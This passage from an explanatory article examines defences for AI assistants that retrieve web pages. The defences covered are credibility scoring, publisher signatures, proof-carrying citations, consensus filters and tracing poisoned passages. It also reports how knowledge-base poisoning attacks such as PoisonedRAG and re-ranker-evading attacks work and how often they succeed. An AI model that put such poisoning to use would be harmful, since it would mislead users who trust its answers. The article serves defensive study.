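```

Only the fetching and checking programs can write to the last three lines. A forger who types "Signature: valid" into an article changes only the text field, which doesn't affect decisions the software makes from the other fields. This protection ends if the software pastes the whole record into the model's prompt. The result also goes out of date, so the software should periodically recheck for revocation and ask the publisher whether it has withdrawn the article.

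### Putting credibility into the ranking

The software could refuse every page without a good result, but it would then lose most of the web. A milder option is to rank pages by both relevance and credibility. Liu, Che and Li (2026), in *TrustRAG*, propose this formula:

score = α × relevance + β × credibility

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the question and the document, and α and β set how much each part counts. In TrustRAG, a committee of experts scores each document before anyone asks a question about it. The document's credibility is the sum of their scores divided by the highest possible total. If ten experts score the *Gazette*'s report out of 10 and their scores add up to 80, its credibility is 0.8.

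Suppose the report's relevance is also 0.8. The clone's author has copied the likely wording of the question, so the clone's relevance is 0.95, but no expert has endorsed it and its credibility is 0. With these invented numbers, the ranking depends on the weights:

| Weight on relevance | Weight on credibility | *Gazette*'s score | Clone's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
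| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

If the two weights add up to 1, the *Gazette* ranks higher only once the weight on credibility reaches about 0.16. But an honest page that no expert has scored gets a credibility score of zero, just like the clone, so increasing that weight lowers both.

Much of TrustRAG's design protects the scores from tampering. The experts' votes stay secret so nobody can bribe or threaten them. Each expert attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing anything else, that the voter is registered, has not already scored the document in that round, and gave a score within the allowed range. A group of computers adds up the scores without any of them seeing an individual vote. The totals go onto blockchains, which are shared records that are very hard to rewrite. A user can rerun the ranking to check that the service followed its own formula.

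One of the paper's stated assumptions is "Scores ≠ Truth", meaning that a high score shows only that the experts approved the document. The system can't help if enough experts collude or misjudge the document, and it doesn't defend against hidden instructions to the model.

The tests measured how long the cryptography took. Proving that a vote was valid took between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds on a laptop with the faster of two methods, and adding up the votes took about 1.1 seconds whether there were 20 or 100. Nearly all of this happens before a user asks anything. But the researchers didn't plant any false documents, so there is no evidence yet of how well the ranking resists manipulation.

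The experts' time would probably cost far more than the computing. The paper suggests using the system for breaking news, but the experts would have to read the *Gazette*'s report before it could be given any credibility. Germain's hot-dog ranking spread in less than a day. A score for the publisher would be available at once, though it would be weaker evidence about any one article. Liu, Che and Li describe an earlier system, by Lu and colleagues, that scores sources this way and updates the scores from users' feedback. It reportedly did about as well with both good and bad sources as a centralised system did with only reliable ones.

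### How much a signature should count

A signature is useful evidence only if honest publishers sign more often than manipulators do. Let a be the share of honest pages with a valid signature, and b the share of manipulative pages with one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a page is honest change as follows:

odds with a valid signature = odds before × a / b

odds without one = odds before × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

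The table starts from even odds and uses illustrative values of a and b, because nobody has measured either for articles.

| Honest pages signed (a) | Manipulative pages signed (b) | Chance of honesty with a signature | Chance of honesty without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 0.02% | 91% | 50% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The top row is closest to the present, since roughly 0.2% of news pictures had credentials in July. A signature multiplies the odds that a page is honest by ten, but only two honest pages in a thousand have one. A missing signature barely changes the odds, multiplying them by 0.998.

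In the middle row, signing has become normal. 900 of 1,000 honest pages and 50 of 1,000 manipulative ones are signed, so the odds that a signed page is honest are 18 to 1. An assistant that refused unsigned pages would exclude 950 manipulative pages and 100 honest ones. Those 100 would probably include many small newspapers, personal sites and newsrooms that have to hide their identity.

How harshly to treat an unsigned page also depends on the starting odds that it is honest. If 95% of the pages on a subject are honest, those odds are 19 to 1, and a missing signature cuts them to 2 to 1. The page is still probably honest, so refusing it would usually be a mistake.

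In the bottom row, manipulators sign as often as everyone else, so a signature doesn't help tell them apart. This could easily happen if certificates were free and automatic and the software accepted any valid signature, just as phishing sites can get valid HTTPS certificates. Falsehoods that their authors would willingly sign, like Germain's, also count towards b.

A signature check gives much stronger evidence when the software uses it only to test whether a page really comes from the publisher it names. Suppose the *Gazette* has announced that it signs everything. Of the pages that claim to be its articles, perhaps 99% of the real ones still have a valid signature when they arrive, and only 0.1% of the fakes have one, through a stolen key. If a page was equally likely to be real or fake before the check, a missing signature lowers the chance that it is real to about 1%. This would work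 even if the *Gazette* were the only paper in the country that signed its articles.

### Citations, and passages that nobody cites

After the model writes its answer, the software should build each citation from the stored record rather than let the model write it. The model then can't invent a web address or credit the *Gazette* with the clone's words. It can still attach a genuine citation to a sentence that the cited passage doesn't support.

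A stricter design is Proof-Carrying Answers, a protocol by Shukla and Joshi that Liu, Che and Li also describe. Every passage carries a signature and a short proof that it belongs to a fixed collection. The system includes a claim in its answer only if all the passages supporting it pass the check.

The proof uses a Merkle tree. A program hashes every passage, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains, which the collection's operator signs. To check one passage among a million, a program needs only about 20 other hashes. The operator can sign after software has cut up the articles, so the cutting doesn't break the signature. But the signature proves only that the passage was in the operator's collection, not that the *Gazette* wrote it, so the clone's passages would also pass if they got into the collection.

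*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) argues that passages an answer never cites can still influence it, even when every document is authentic and every citation is correct. An attacker who can't forge a signature could exploit this by getting a page retrieved alongside the genuine ones.

Their evidence is one worked example. They gave a small model with 3 billion parameters ten passages and asked whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited the right two passages. They then removed each passage in turn and ran the model again. By their measure, seven uncited passages influenced the output, while one of the two cited passages had little influence.

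These numbers are weaker than they look. The researchers set the threshold so that about half the passages counted as "influential", and the model could cite at most two, so some uncited passages were almost bound to qualify. The average influence score was 0.97 out of 1, which means even the passages labelled as weak must have scored at least about 0.65. The score mostly reflects changes in the answer's wording, so a rephrased "yes" counts as influence. The researchers ran their full system on 7,405 questions but skipped the influence test on those because it would have required running the model eleven times per question.

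The argument is still sound, since a model reads everything in its prompt. An assistant could reduce the risk by giving the model only passages that would be acceptable to cite. It could also record every passage the model received, so that someone investigating a false answer could check the uncited ones too.

### What the large vendors offer

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock all gave developers citations or source addresses with retrieved material, but none offered cryptographic provenance for the documents. Ansari published the paper in September but used vendor documents dated 22 May 2026, so the finding doesn't cover features added since then. Ansari also surveyed Amazon less closely than the others.

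Ansari also rated how well these citation records would hold up against twelve combinations of adversary role and skill. The protection was partial in four cases, inadequate in two and adequate in none. The other six didn't apply.

The vendors already check signatures elsewhere in their products. Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks so that its servers can confirm Claude wrote them when a developer sends them back. Google does something similar, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing. Checking publishers' signatures would take more work, because the vendors would have to handle other organisations' certificates and keep the original files. But the bigger obstacle is probably that few articles are signed.

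### Looking for consensus among passages

An assistant can also compare the retrieved passages and discard those that disagree with the majority, a common defence that needs no help from publishers.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a separate model that reads the question alone and then with each passage. For each passage, the software records how the model's internal state changes and subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic. It then finds the geometric median of the results, the point with the smallest total distance to them all, and removes the passages furthest from it. It uses the geometric median as the centre because a few extreme passages can't move it far.

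They compared this with five older defences under three attacks, usually with one planted passage among ten. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard question set built from Google searches and Wikipedia. The TrustRAG in the table is a 2025 system unrelated to the one with expert committees.

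| Defence | Main method | Correct answers with no attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 78% | 36–57% |
| InstructRAG | Tells the model to resist bad passages | 86% | 25–31% |
| CrAM | Checks passages against each other | 75% | 28–33% |
| AstuteRAG | Compares passages with the model's own knowledge | 80% | 6–19% |
| TrustRAG (2025) | Compares passages with the model's own knowledge | 81% | 7–9% |
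| RobustRAG | Gets an answer from each passage separately | 67% | 6–7% |
| RAGSentinel | Discards passages far from the consensus | 71% | 3–5% |

RAGSentinel let through the fewest attacks, but it also discarded useful passages. When there was no attack, it lowered accuracy by 0 to 15 percentage points across the three models and three question sets. The 2025 TrustRAG gave more correct answers in this test, both with and without an attack. Some of that may be due to the questions, because a model can often answer questions about Wikipedia facts from its training data, which wouldn't include the result of last week's water test in Northport.

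Consensus works only while most passages are honest. With two planted passages out of ten, attacks on RAGSentinel succeeded less than 14% of the time. With four or more, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. On an obscure subject, planted pages may well be the majority, and the filter could throw out the only honest passage. Consensus therefore protects best on subjects with many honest pages, where planted posts were already less effective in the experiments on public platforms.

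A consensus filter could use signatures to count all passages signed with one key as one source, though an operator could get around this by registering more companies to obtain more keys.

### Stronger attacks

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* how quickly results like these can date. Their re-ranker, trained only on honest documents, cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG, a widely studied attack, from 73% to 35%, and that of another attack from 86% to 3%. Tests without a re-ranker may therefore exaggerate the danger from older attacks.

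The team then built an attack to get past re-rankers. It succeeded 72.2% of the time with no further defence, 69.2% with RobustRAG and 48.0% with the 2025 TrustRAG. Systems using these defences also took five to seven times as long to answer. The strongest version of the attack requires access to the re-ranker, but a version that doesn't still succeeded 63.0% of the time when there was no further defence.

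RobustRAG did far better in Quan's test, and the number of planted passages probably explains much of the difference. Yang's team planted five documents per question in a system that gave the model only five passages. The reported retrieval score implies that about four of those five were planted, so no defence that follows the majority could be expected to work. However, even one planted document made the attack succeed 58.6% of the time when the team used neither defence. Quan's main tests didn't include this attack, so it is unclear how well RAGSentinel would perform against it.

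Filters that look for strange writing do no better. Xu and colleagues point out that many defences assume planted text is unusual, while newer attacks use fluent text that resembles the honest documents. In their survey, 31 of the 64 attack papers aimed to affect unknown future questions or extract whatever they could from a collection, but only two of the 56 defence papers dealt with those aims. Researchers have therefore barely tested defences against an operator who wants to change every answer about a candidate, rather than the answer to one known question.

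All these experiments let the attacker put documents directly into the collection. On the open web, a forger also has to get a page indexed and retrieved, which Guerra's team found hard to do with new domains. The laboratory rates are therefore best used to compare defences, not to forecast how any assistant will perform.

### Tracing a false answer to its source

An operator can also wait for a false answer and find out which pages caused it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, built a system called RAGOrigin for this. It starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user has reported, and works as follows:

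1. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and gives the model five passages at a time, working down the list. It stops when half the groups no longer produce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen suspects.
2. It scores each suspect on its similarity to the question, on how well another model can predict the question from it, and on how strongly it leads that model to the wrong answer.
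3. It averages the scores and splits the suspects into two groups. The operator removes the group with the higher scores.

The team tested RAGOrigin on five collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, against nine attacks that had succeeded 69% to 100% of the time. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of the honest passages it examined and missed about 1% or fewer of the planted ones. After the team removed the flagged passages, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each trace took about two seconds on a powerful machine and cost less than a tenth of a cent. By contrast, a filter for unusual wording missed nearly every planted passage in one collection.

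Tracing can't help the people who believed the answer before somebody reported it. That delay matters if the false answer is about whether tap water is safe. The method also relies on honest reports. RAGOrigin looks for the passages that produced an answer and doesn't check whether the answer is true, so if a campaigner reported a true answer as false, it might flag the accurate pages behind it. Someone would have to check the facts before removing anything.

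Signatures would make tracing more useful. Without them, an operator who removes one planted page may be unable to recognise the next one from the same source. If the page is signed, the operator can find everything else the same key signed and treat new pages from that signer with more suspicion. The forger would then need a new certificate as well as a new page.
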